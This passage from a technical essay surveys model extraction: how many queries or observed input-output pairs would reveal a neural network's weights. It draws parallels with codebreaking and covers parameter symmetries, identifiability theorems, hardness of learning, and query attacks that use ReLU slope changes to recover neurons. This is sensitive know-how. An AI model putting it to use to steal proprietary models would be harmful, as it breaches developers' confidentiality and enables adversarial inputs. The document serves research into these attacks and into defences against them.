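Access to exact scores therefore greatly lowers the minimum for a large model. A system that returned a 16-bit logit for each of its 50,000 tokens could provide up to 800,000 bits per query, which would reduce the minimum for a million weights from a million tokens to 20 queries. The real number would be higher because the logits are not independent. The information would still come only from scores the observer could not predict, and not from seeing the expected word ranked first.

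Errors work in a similar way. Suppose that, in the second row of the table, seven of the eight candidate models answer a question correctly and one makes a mistake. A correct answer eliminates one candidate and provides 0.19 bits. The mistake eliminates seven and provides all 3 bits, but the observer will see it only one time in eight. A log of a good model's answers to easy questions will contain few mistakes, so much of it may carry almost no information about the weights.

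### Choosing inputs that separate the candidates

An adversary who can send queries can choose ones whose outputs are hard to predict. Shannon noted that a test reveals most when its possible results are equally likely. In the letter-replacement cipher, testing a single key out of 26! yields around 10⁻²⁵ bits on average. If an analyst could always find a test that split the remaining keys in half, about 88 tests would be enough to identify the key.

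Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues argue in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) that extracting a model is essentially the same problem as active learning, in which a program chooses the examples whose labels it sees. Their simplest case is a model with one secret number, a threshold, that outputs "no" for every input below the threshold and "yes" for every input above it. If the threshold is between 0 and 1, each query at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, so ten queries locate the threshold to within 0.001.

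An observer who sees the model's answers only to random inputs learns much more slowly than one who chooses the inputs. An input is informative only if it falls inside the range still in doubt. Once that range has shrunk to a hundredth of its original width, the observer can already predict the answers to 99 out of 100 inputs. The number of random examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the precision required, while the number of chosen queries grows only with the logarithm of that precision.

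Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested active learning on models that separate two classes with a flat boundary. The largest, trained on a dataset of digits, took 64 numbers as input. Using only "yes" or "no" answers, their program needed 900 queries, costing nine cents at Amazon's prices, to recover the boundary's direction with an error of at most 0.0001. The theoretical minimum is roughly 840 queries, because a direction in 64 dimensions consists of 63 independent numbers, each number takes about 13.3 bits to specify to that precision, and each answer provides at most one bit. If the server had returned exact confidence values, 65 queries would have been enough.

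They also tried a server that gave the wrong answer at random 40% of the time. A different program then needed 36,546 queries to reach the same precision. Each answer carries at most 0.029 bits, because random error accounts for the other 0.971 bits of its uncertainty, so the attack needs at least about 29,000 queries. The noise made the attack take about forty times as many queries but did not prevent it.

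These models are very simple. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that for some kinds of model, choosing the inputs has little or no advantage over using random examples. In a deep neural network, it is also very hard to work out which candidates an output rules out, and therefore which input to try next.

An adversary who only wants to copy a model's useful behaviour needs answers that are informative about that behaviour. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) found that having data similar to the original training data mattered more to such adversaries than their strategy for choosing queries. The paper illustrates why with a classifier whose boundary is a straight line with one unknown slope, which two examples can determine. If the designer adds bends to the line in regions that no real input reaches, there are nine unknowns, and an adversary who doesn't know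 which regions matter needs at least ten examples. Many of the answers would then reveal only parameters that don't affect how the model behaves in use.

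## Can input-output pairs single out one set of weights?

Even with every input-output pair a model could produce and unlimited computing power, an adversary could not tell which weights the developer's server holds, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function.

### Changes that no output can detect

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order in which the network adds the same numbers. A layer of 256 neurons therefore has 256! equivalent versions, or about 8.6 × 10⁵⁰⁶. Picking one takes about 1,684 bits of information, none of which the outputs provide.

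ReLU networks also allow the rescaling described earlier. For every x,

3·max(0, 2x − 1) = 6·max(0, x − 0.5).

The factor here is 2, but any positive number works, so each neuron has a continuous range of equivalent settings. Networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, cannot be rescaled this way. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights does not change the network's outputs.

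Enigma had a small redundancy of this kind. The left-hand rotor had no further rotor to advance, so shifting its ring setting and starting position by the same amount left the cipher unchanged. The ring settings therefore multiply the number of keys by 26² rather than 26³.

Reordering and rescaling apply to every ReLU network. Mathematicians call any further freedom to change the weights without changing the outputs a hidden symmetry. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes four sources. The simplest is a neuron that never switches on. A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, so a neuron in the next layer with only negative incoming weights and a negative bias always outputs zero, and small changes to those weights have no effect. If two neurons in successive layers are never on at the same time, the weight between them is irrelevant. A later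 layer can also erase distinctions that earlier layers made. Finally, if a layer's outputs all lie in a flat slice of the available space, the next layer's weights can vary in ways that make no difference on that slice.

Neurons that never switch off cause trouble too, because they act as plain linear functions and only their sum matters. Whenever x is at least 0,

max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x + 4) = max(0, x + 2) + max(0, x + 3) = 2x + 5.

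At x = −3, one pair of neurons outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, so anyone who could feed in −3 could tell them apart. But if x comes from an earlier ReLU layer, it can't be negative, and nobody can tell the pairs apart from their outputs.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a larger freedom in their attention layers, which let each token draw on information from other tokens. An attention layer has several heads. Each head multiplies the tokens by a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, and its score for a pair of tokens x and y is

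(xQ)(yK)ᵀ = x(QKᵀ)yᵀ.

Only the product QKᵀ affects the score. For any invertible matrix P, replacing Q with QP and K with K(P⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged because P and P⁻¹ cancel. The same cancellation is possible between the value matrix V, which determines what information a head passes on, and the output matrix O, which converts it for the next step. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a 2025 survey, notes that the heads can also be reordered. In a head of width 128, P contains 128² = 16,384 numbers that can be chosen almost freely, and the value-output pair allows another 16,384.

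### What counts as recovering a model

The usual aim is therefore a functionally equivalent model, and Carlini and colleagues define a version that allows for small errors. They call two models f and g (ε,δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr_{x∈S}[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the largest error that counts as agreement, and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may be larger. If ε is 0.001 and δ is one in a billion, the outputs differ by at most 0.001 on all but one input in a billion. If both are zero, the models agree exactly. The choice of S also matters. For example, the pairs of always-on neurons are perfectly equivalent for x ≥ 0 but differ at x = −3.

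One equivalent set of weights is enough for nearly everything an adversary might want. The adversary can use it to get the same answers as the original without paying fees. Its slopes are also the same, because they depend only on the function the weights compute. An adversary can use these slopes to design inputs that cause mistakes. Carlini and colleagues cite such attacks as one reason companies keep models secret.

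However, two equivalent networks can stop being equivalent when someone trains both on the same new data, because the size of a training step depends on the scale of the weights. An equivalent copy also does not determine which reward produced the behaviour.

Symmetries therefore do not protect a model. A network with many of them simply has fewer numbers that an adversary needs to find.

### When the function determines the weights

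Several theorems show that, under certain conditions, a network's full input-output function determines its weights except for the ordinary symmetries. Mathematicians then call the weights identifiable. Sussmann proved this for tanh networks in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (1992), provided that no smaller network computes the same function. In that case, only reordering neurons and flipping signs can change the weights without changing the function. Vlačić and Bölcskei note in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (2019) that the earliest such results cover only networks with one hidden layer between input and output.

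Fefferman extended the result to tanh networks of any depth in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). His theorem also recovers the architecture, which the codebreakers had to know before they could use a crib. The theorem applies to generic weights, meaning weights without special coincidences. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993), by Fefferman and Markel, lists some of these coincidences. No weight or bias may be zero, and no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value. The ratio of two weights that leave the same neuron must not be a fraction with a denominator below a bound that depends on the layer's width.

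Weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy these conditions with probability 1. Weights stored as 16-bit numbers often would not, because the ratio of two such numbers is a fraction with a fairly small denominator. Such weights may still be identifiable, because Fefferman and Markel called their conditions "more than adequate" and hoped someone would find weaker ones.

ReLU networks need a different argument, based on where each neuron switches on. In the first layer, the inputs at which a neuron switches form a flat boundary. In later layers, the boundary bends wherever it crosses that of an earlier neuron, so the bends show which neuron is in the earlier layer. Rolnick and Kording, in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), used this geometry to reconstruct the weights. Their theorem requires that the boundaries of each pair of neurons in adjacent layers cross, and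 that the output's slope changes visibly at the boundaries around these crossings.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out two limits to this theorem. It rules out alternatives only among weights that meet the same geometric conditions, and in the last hidden layer it does not determine on which side of its boundary each neuron is on. For example,

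max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) = max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 1) + 1

for every x. Both networks have neurons that switch at 0 and 1, but each neuron is on where its counterpart is off. The example depends on an exact cancellation between the two neurons, and Grillo and Montúfar show that generic weights exclude it.

In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020), Phuong and Lampert found that some weight settings are identifiable in every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output, provided that the input and hidden layers are at least two units wide. Grigsby and colleagues found the same for architectures whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar have now covered every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide. Each of these architectures has an open set of identifiable weight settings, which means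 a region of positive volume.

Their result also shows that the number of quantities to find is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one arbitrary scale. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output has 100,609 weights, including biases, so up to 100,481 independent numbers affect what it computes.

However, the existence of identifiable weights does not mean that a particular network has them. Grigsby and colleagues tested 5,000 random settings for each of several small architectures, with the input and all hidden layers equally wide. For each setting they counted the independent ways in which small changes to the weights could alter the outputs. If the count reaches its maximum, no continuous hidden symmetry is present. The share of networks that reached it was:

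| Width | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The true shares may be higher, because the count used a finite sample of inputs and could miss effects that appear only on other inputs. The networks were also tiny and untrained. Still, the shares fell sharply with depth, which suggests that deep networks commonly have some redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling.

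Even networks with no unnecessary neurons can have this redundancy. Grillo and Montúfar constructed networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, although removing any neuron would change it. They did this by putting two always-on neurons in the last hidden layer. The construction works for architectures with at least two hidden layers, four neurons in the last of them and two outputs. In these architectures, the function determines the weights in one region of weight space but not in another, even though both regions contain only networks of the smallest possible size. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) showed in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* that in some cases the equivalent weights also form disconnected sets.

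### Results for transformers

For a single attention layer, the symmetries described above are normally the only ones. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem that establishes this. The theorem applies when the four matrices in each head have full rank, so that none of their columns is redundant, and no two heads have the same product QKᵀ. Almost all weights satisfy both conditions.

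Many current language models mark the position of each token with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This puts a rotation between Q and Kᵀ, so most choices of P no longer cancel. Tran and colleagues prove that only matrices that commute with all the rotations still do. In a head of width 128, this reduces the freedom in the query-key pair from 16,384 numbers to 128, while the value-output pair still has all 16,384. Rotary encoding therefore makes the query and key matrices much easier to determine.

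In grouped-query attention, several query matrices share one key matrix and one value matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that the heads in a group must all use the same P, again assuming full rank.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, consider an observer who sees much less, only a single number computed at the last token. If two heads always give the same attention scores, the output depends only on the sum of their contributions, so Kim and Kim treat them as one head. They prove that the outputs on all three-token sequences determine the resulting list of heads, if each token can be any real-valued vector. A chatbot user, however, can send only tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

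A transformer block combines attention with normalisation and a feed-forward network. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) try to recover two matrix products for each attention head, one for the scores and one for the values, rather than the separate matrices. They also absorb the normalisation layers' scaling factors into the neighbouring matrices, because the two cannot be told apart from the outputs. Together with the feed-forward weights, these products reproduce the block exactly for every input. Normalisation also keeps the vectors entering the feed-forward network within a ball of fixed radius, so a neuron whose boundary lies outside the ball is always on or always off, and its weights cannot be identified individually.

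There is no comparable theorem for a full language model with dozens of blocks. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes the identifiability of deep models with ordinary, non-linear attention as an open problem. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries across the layers of deep models. Some symmetries appear only when the layers are connected. For instance, in models that use RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation, one can rotate the vectors that pass between layers and adjust every layer to match. Undiscovered symmetries would add to the number of equivalent copies, but an adversary would need only one copy.

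### From the whole function to a finite number of pairs

Almost all these theorems assume that the observer knows the output for every input. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) gives conditions under which knowing the function on part of the input space is enough. But even a small part contains infinitely many inputs, and a real observer has only a finite list. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) studies this finite case.

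Sontag (2002), in *For Differential Equations with r Parameters, 2r+1 Experiments Are Enough for Identification*, proved that 2r + 1 experiments reveal everything about a system's r unknown parameters, such as the rates of chemical reactions, that any number of experiments could reveal. The measurements must be exact, and the results must depend analytically on the inputs and parameters, which means that a power series describes them near every point. Tanh networks and softmax attention meet this second condition.

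The figure of 2r + 1 inputs comes from comparing two candidate models with r weights each, or 2r weights in total. Requiring both models to give the same output for an input adds one equation, which normally removes one degree of freedom. After 2r inputs, only isolated coincidences should remain, and one more input eliminates those. The remaining candidates are models that no experiment could tell apart, such as reordered versions of the same network.

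A smooth model with one million weights would thus need up to 2,000,001 exact outputs. Some models need far fewer. Two pairs are enough for f(x) = ax + b, although Sontag's theorem only guarantees success with five. Almost any 2r + 1 inputs from a continuous range will do, so a purely passive observer could in principle have enough evidence to determine the weights, although computing them is a separate problem. The theorem gives no such guarantee for inputs made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

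It also fails for ReLU networks. Suppose a model computes max(0, x − b), where the only unknown is b and its true value is 0.999. By Sontag's count, three inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1 should be enough to determine b. But there is a 99.7% chance that all three fall below 0.999 and give zero, which would also fit b = 0.9995 or b = 2. This happens because small changes to a ReLU neuron's parameters don't affect its output at inputs where it is off, whereas all of a smooth function's parameters affect its output across the whole input range.

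Rounding removes the guarantee for smooth models as well. If f(x) = 3x + 2 gives 5 at x = 1 and 11 at x = 3, and the observer sees only outputs rounded to the nearest whole number, the slope could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5. At x = 101 the correct answer is 305, but the models that fit both observations predict anything from about 255 to 355. Zheng and colleagues note more generally that an adversary cannot recover information lost in rounding by calculating more precisely afterwards.

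Large networks show the same pattern without any deliberate rounding. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. All had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than ten times as much. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Their experiment shows that ordinary data may reveal little about behaviour on unusual inputs. It does not show that all 50 models would fit one log of outputs, because equally accurate models can still give different answers.

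Weights that fit every observed pair but give wrong outputs for other inputs resemble the bombe's false stops. However, the bombe's operators could reject false stops one at a time until only the true setting was left.

Near any setting of the weights that fits a finite set of rounded outputs, there are usually countless others that also fit. Another input-output pair rules out some of them but still leaves more than one. Many of the remaining settings behave almost exactly like the original, so mistaking one of them for it does little harm. Others could match the original on years of ordinary traffic and then differ on a kind of input that nobody has yet sent. An adversary who can send queries could test for such differences, but one who can only observe has to wait until another user happens to send an input that reveals them.

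## Can weights be computed from pairs the adversary only observes?

An observer with a long log of a model's inputs and outputs may have enough evidence to determine its weights and still be unable to compute them. This gap is very large for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. Two 128-bit blocks of plaintext and their ciphertexts almost certainly determine a 128-bit AES key, but trying every key at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years, and nobody has published a much faster method.

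Similar gaps exist for functions that machine-learning theorists study. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts, Valiant pointed out in 1984 that pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, can be identified from few examples but are hard to learn. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) proves the same for a class of ReLU networks with two hidden layers. If a learner can try every candidate network, the number of random examples it needs to identify the right one grows at most in proportion to the size of the network's input. Assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no algorithm can learn the class from such examples in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

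### Training sets built to be hard

Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) that even a tiny network can be hard to fit to a list of input-output pairs. Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs + if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and − otherwise. Deciding whether any weights reproduce a given list of pairs is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found one.

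The proof turns a puzzle into a list of pairs. The puzzle is to split some people into two teams so that no committee on a given list ends up entirely on one team. Suppose there are three people, and the committees are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The pairs are:

| Inputs | Output | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | + | A fixed reference point |
| 100, 010, 001 | − | The three people |
| 110, 011 | + | The two committees |

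One solution puts persons 1 and 3 on one team and person 2 on the other. It translates into two hidden units, which are on when

−x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −½ and 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −½.

The network outputs + when both hidden units are on. The inputs 100 and 001 switch off the first unit, 010 switches off the second, and the other three inputs leave both on. Conversely, any weights that fit the pairs in this way give a division into teams. Blum and Rivest add six more pairs, using three extra inputs, to rule out other ways of combining the hidden units.

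Knowing that some weights fit the log, as an adversary does when the log comes from a real model, does not help in the worst case. A program that always found fitting weights within a known time whenever they existed would also solve the original problem, because its failure to find any in that time would prove that the puzzle had no solution.

However, the theorem concerns lists of pairs that someone has designed to be hard, and an ordinary log may be much easier. It also requires the learner to use one particular network. Blum and Rivest describe a similar three-node network that is just as hard to train, but a simpler model can always fit the same examples in polynomial time if it also receives the products of pairs of inputs. An adversary who only wants to reproduce the answers could use the simpler model, but it would not reveal the original weights.

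### Random inputs

Later theorems let the learner produce any kind of model that predicts well. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, base theirs on generators that stretch n secret bits into a much longer list. A public rule computes each bit in the list from a small, fixed number of the secret bits, whose positions are also public. They assume that for some such rules, no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the list from random bits.

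Each bit in the list gives an input-output pair. The input specifies which secret bits to combine, and the output is the result. A learner that could predict new outputs could also tell the list from random bits, which nobody can predict. Small networks can compute these functions, so learning such networks must be hard too.

This argument covers networks with a single hidden layer when the inputs can come from any distribution, even if the number of hidden neurons grows extremely slowly with the size of the input. It also covers networks with three layers of ReLUs when the inputs are Gaussian, meaning each number is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The Gaussian case is closer to passive observation because nobody has arranged the inputs to make learning difficult.

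*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of hidden layers to two. Its proof assumes that a problem called learning with rounding is hard. In this problem, someone holds a secret list of whole numbers and publishes random lists. For each public list, they multiply its entries by the matching secret entries, add up the products, take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number and publish only a rounded version. If the secret is (3, 8), the public list is (2, 5) and the divisor is 10, the sum is 46 and the remainder is 6, but observers might learn only that it is at least 5. Observers could find the secret from exact remainders by solving linear equations, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it from rounded ones. The security of several proposed ciphers depends on this.

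These functions take whole numbers as inputs, so the proof has to convert them to Gaussian inputs. It uses a method that Chen, Gollakota and colleagues refined from Daniely and Vardi's. In the simple case where the original inputs are bits, the network converts each real number to a bit according to its sign. If a number is too close to zero to convert reliably, the network outputs zero. Anyone with a pair from the original problem can therefore make a Gaussian pair without knowing the secret, by replacing each bit with a random Gaussian number of the matching sign and working out the network's output. A program that learned the network from Gaussian pairs would also learn the original function.

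Chen, Gollakota and colleagues also prove a result that needs no cryptographic assumption. It applies to algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, which include most methods with proven guarantees for learning networks. Daniely and Vardi caution that this class excludes stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, because that method uses individual examples.

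The question was open in 2022 for networks with one hidden layer and exact outputs. Even when all the output weights are positive, the best known method for Gaussian inputs took longer than polynomial time. According to *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024), a little noise makes the problem hard in general if another lattice-based assumption holds.

### What choosing the inputs makes possible

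A learner who can send queries avoids many of these difficulties. For ReLU networks, the main results compare as follows:

| Hidden layers | Random Gaussian inputs | Inputs the learner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One | No polynomial-time method known in 2022 for every network | Polynomial time for every network, to any chosen accuracy |
| Two | Hard for some networks | Exact recovery in polynomial time for a large class |
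| A larger fixed number | Hard for some networks | Also hard for some networks |

Being able to choose inputs already helped with the threshold units that Blum and Rivest studied. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang start with two inputs that give different answers. A hidden unit switches somewhere on the line between them, and repeatedly testing midpoints finds that point. Enough such points on one unit's boundary determine its weights up to scale. Baum proved in 1991 that this approach can learn networks with up to four hidden units in polynomial time.

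Baum and Lang also compared the query method with ordinary training on two larger random networks, one with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units and one with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units. Ordinary training had fitted only 90% of the examples after 150 hours of computing, while the query method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. But examples alone can be enough under some conditions. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm That Learns Two Hidden Unit Nets* (Baum, 1990) gives a method for networks with two hidden units that works whenever each input is as likely as its negative.

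For ReLU networks, the slope of the output changes where a neuron switches on, and the size and direction of the change reveal that neuron's weights. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, turned this idea into a polynomial-time method for all networks with one hidden layer. It finds a good approximation, because exact recovery is not always possible with a limited number of queries. For example, the network

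max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − δ) − max(0, 2x − 2a − δ)

outputs zero everywhere except for a small bump between a and a + δ. If δ is one millionth, a learner may need around a million queries just to find the bump. Missing it hardly affects the average error, which is what the theorem measures.

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) excludes such coincidences and proves exact recovery. The method works for almost all networks with one hidden layer and needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of weights. It also works for many networks with two hidden layers if the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. Practical query attacks have since worked on networks with about a million weights.

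A single attention head is even simpler. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a head that takes a sequence of real-valued vectors and returns one number. Suppose each token is a number, and the head has two secret numbers, w for the attention scores and v for the values. Given only the token 1, the head returns v, say 4. Given the sequence 2, 1, its attention on the first token is α = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and it returns 8α + 4(1 − α). If the output is 7, then α is 0.75 and w is about 1.1. When each token has d numbers, the same approach needs d² + d queries and otherwise only requires solving linear equations.

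A passive observer could also use these equations if the log contained the right short sequences. In longer sequences, attention spreads across all the tokens, so each output mixes many unknowns. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that learning even one attention head from random examples is difficult and that existing guarantees need substantial assumptions.

For H heads and tokens of d numbers, Kim and Kim's method needs 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or 131,057 when H = 8 and d = 64. A method they cite for random examples only learns to predict the outputs, and the exponent in its running time can grow with the cube of H. Kim and Kim's queries don't depend on earlier answers, but they must be sequences with a special structure, such as one token followed by many copies of another, which ordinary traffic would rarely contain.

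Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove that some ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers are hard to learn even when the learner can query any input. The proof builds a pseudorandom function into the network. The result holds if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions is true.

### Hard networks and trained networks

All these hardness theorems show that no efficient method works for every network in some class, but a particular trained network may still be easy to recover. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that the standard definition requires a learner to succeed even on the worst function in the class. The proofs construct these worst-case functions by hiding a cryptographic secret in the weights.

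Still, hardness extends beyond isolated examples. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves that depth-3 ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs remain hard to learn even with a little random noise added to their weights. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) shows that no efficient method works for most networks with one hidden layer and random weights if it must also handle every distribution of inputs. Handling every distribution is a demanding requirement. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) notes that an earlier hardness result of this type let the inputs depend on the particular network. Its own result, as its title suggests, is more favourable to the learner.

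Trained weights are neither random nor chosen to be hard, and logs of real images or text are not Gaussian. No theorem establishes what an observer could compute under these conditions, so experiments are better evidence.

### Searching by small steps

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues point out that ciphers and neural networks both alternate linear steps containing secrets with non-linear steps that everyone knows. But a small mistake in the secret affects them very differently. In a good cipher, one wrong bit in the key changes about half the bits of the output. A key with 127 of its 128 bits correct therefore looks no better than a random guess, and a codebreaker can't find the key by improving a guess one bit at a time.

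In a network, a small error in the weights usually causes a small error in the output. Suppose the true model is f(x) = 3x + 2, and an observer has the right intercept but has guessed a slope of 3.1. At x = 3 the guess gives 11.3 instead of 11, so the slope is a little too high. The observer of a network can therefore start with random weights and repeatedly adjust them to reduce the error on the logged pairs. This is gradient descent, and developers train networks in much the same way.

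Yet the search can get stuck. If the true model is max(0, x − 0.5) and the current guess is max(0, x − 2), the guess outputs zero for every input between 0 and 1. Its error is large, but moving the 2 slightly in either direction doesn't change the error, so the search has no basis for choosing a direction. In larger networks, the search can settle on an arrangement of several neurons that fits fairly well and gets worse with any small change, even though a very different arrangement would fit perfectly.

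Gradual search also lacks a clear test like the bombe's, which could reject a setting after one contradiction. A remaining error of 0.001 might mean that the weights are nearly right and the search should run longer, that the log contains rounded outputs, or that the search has settled on the wrong weights. Even zero error on the log does not guarantee that the weights are right.

### Recovering weights from ordinary images

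*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) presents a way around many of these dead ends. The network with the secret weights is called the teacher, and the students are networks trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Students the same size as the teacher often got stuck. For one teacher with four inputs and four hidden neurons, none of 20 such students reached zero error.

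Wider students have more ways to reach a perfect fit, but they also have surplus neurons, which may duplicate one another, cancel out or contribute nothing useful. Martinelli and colleagues therefore train several wide students from different starting points and group their hidden neurons by the similarity of their incoming weights. A student can match the teacher exactly only if it contains a copy of each teacher neuron, up to scale or sign. The incoming weights of these copies should recur across students, while those of the surplus neurons vary. The researchers keep only one neuron from each recurring group and fine-tune the resulting network. The method recovers deeper networks one layer at a time.

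The test used 150 difficult teachers with 2 to 32 inputs and 2 to 8 hidden neurons. Students four times as wide as the teacher led to the correct weights for 118 teachers (79%), with errors of at most 10⁻¹⁴. For 111 of these, the number of neurons was also exactly right. Most failures were teachers with many hidden neurons per input, but training wider students for longer could recover even the hardest ones.

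They then tried networks trained on three standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). These networks had one hidden layer of 64 to 256 neurons, and the largest had about 200,000 weights. The typical error in the recovered networks' raw scores was between 0.0003 and 0.008. According to the paper's summary, the recovered layers were less than 10% larger than the originals, but its detailed results show this for only 10 of the 15 networks. In the worst case, a ReLU network trained on photographs, the recovered version had nearly twice as many neurons as the original. The method also recovered a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, but added four extra neurons to the last hidden layer.

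The researchers used ordinary images, which they did not tailor to the teacher or choose in response to its answers. In most tests, the images came from the dataset the teacher was trained on. In one test, the students learned a digit classifier from its answers to pictures of clothing and recovered its weights about as well. So this is close to a successful known-plaintext attack, and it shows that passive observation can be enough to recover the weights of small trained networks.

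However, training the students on raw scores rather than just the most likely label made recovery easier. A real log might cover a much narrower range of inputs, and Martinelli and colleagues do not know how many inputs the method needs or which kinds are informative. They attribute its small scale mainly to the computing needed to get the error low enough in larger networks. Distilling a large model's behaviour into another model is much easier because the copy need not fit so closely or contain the same neurons.

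### Ciphers inside networks

A developer could also deliberately make a network hard to recover by building a cipher into it. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU networks that compute ciphers such as AES, for uses such as decrypting an input or checking a user's authorisation. A cipher takes bits as input, but a network also accepts 0.5 or any other real number, and the cipher's designers never considered how it should handle such inputs.

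Gerault and colleagues show that this breaks the most natural way of building a cipher from ReLUs. The network matches the cipher on every input made of bits, but its outputs for values between 0 and 1 expose the key. The work grows in proportion to the size of the problem, whereas the time needed to try every key doubles with each additional bit. The attack succeeded in every test on full AES with a 128-bit key.

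The attack requires chosen inputs. If a log contains only binary inputs, its input-output pairs are the same as those from any other implementation of AES and no more useful for finding the key. The network's continuity therefore helps an adversary who can query it with values between those of the bits, but not one who only observes its normal use.

Gerault and colleagues also give a general way to protect such networks by adding a few layers and a modest number of neurons, and they prove it secure for exact real numbers. Computers round, however, and in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) used rounding to recover the key from a protected version of AES. The attack worked in all four common number formats they tried, so higher precision alone did not prevent it. They propose a small change that blocks the attack, but nobody has yet proved that the whole construction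 is secure on a computer that rounds.

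## What can be recovered when the adversary chooses the inputs?

Researchers who could choose every input have recovered the weights of small networks to many decimal places. By December 2026 they had done the same for one artificial transformer block with about a million weights. Most of this work relies on a property of ReLU networks that Carlini and colleagues turned into a practical method in 2020.

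### How a change of slope exposes a neuron

The output of a ReLU network changes in a straight line with the input until some neuron switches on or off. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and one of its neurons contributes

3·max(0, 2a − b − 1)

to the output. At a = 1 and b = 1, the expression 2a − b − 1 is exactly zero, so the neuron is about to switch. Cryptographers call such an input a critical point. On one side of it the neuron is off, and small changes to a and b have no effect on its contribution. On the other side, raising a by 0.1 adds 0.6 to the output and raising b by 0.1 subtracts 0.3. The slope, written with one number for each input, therefore changes from (0, 0) to (6, −3).

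The neuron's incoming weights are (2, −1), and the change in slope is three times that. An adversary who doesn't know about the factor of three still learns the direction (2, −1), meaning that the weight on a is twice as large as the weight on b and has the opposite sign. The scale remains unknown because 3·max(0, 2a − b − 1) and max(0, 6a − 3b − 3) are the same function. Every ReLU network allows this rescaling, so the adversary can pick any positive scale. The critical point then gives the bias, since with weights of 2 and −1, only a bias of −1 makes the total zero at a = 1 and b = 1.

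The other neurons do not change this difference in slope. Suppose the rest of the network adds 4a + b near this point. The slope is then (4, 1) on one side and (10, −2) on the other, so the difference is still (6, −3). More generally, a first-layer neuron that contributes c·max(0, w·x + β) changes the slope by c·w when it switches, provided no other neuron switches at the same point.

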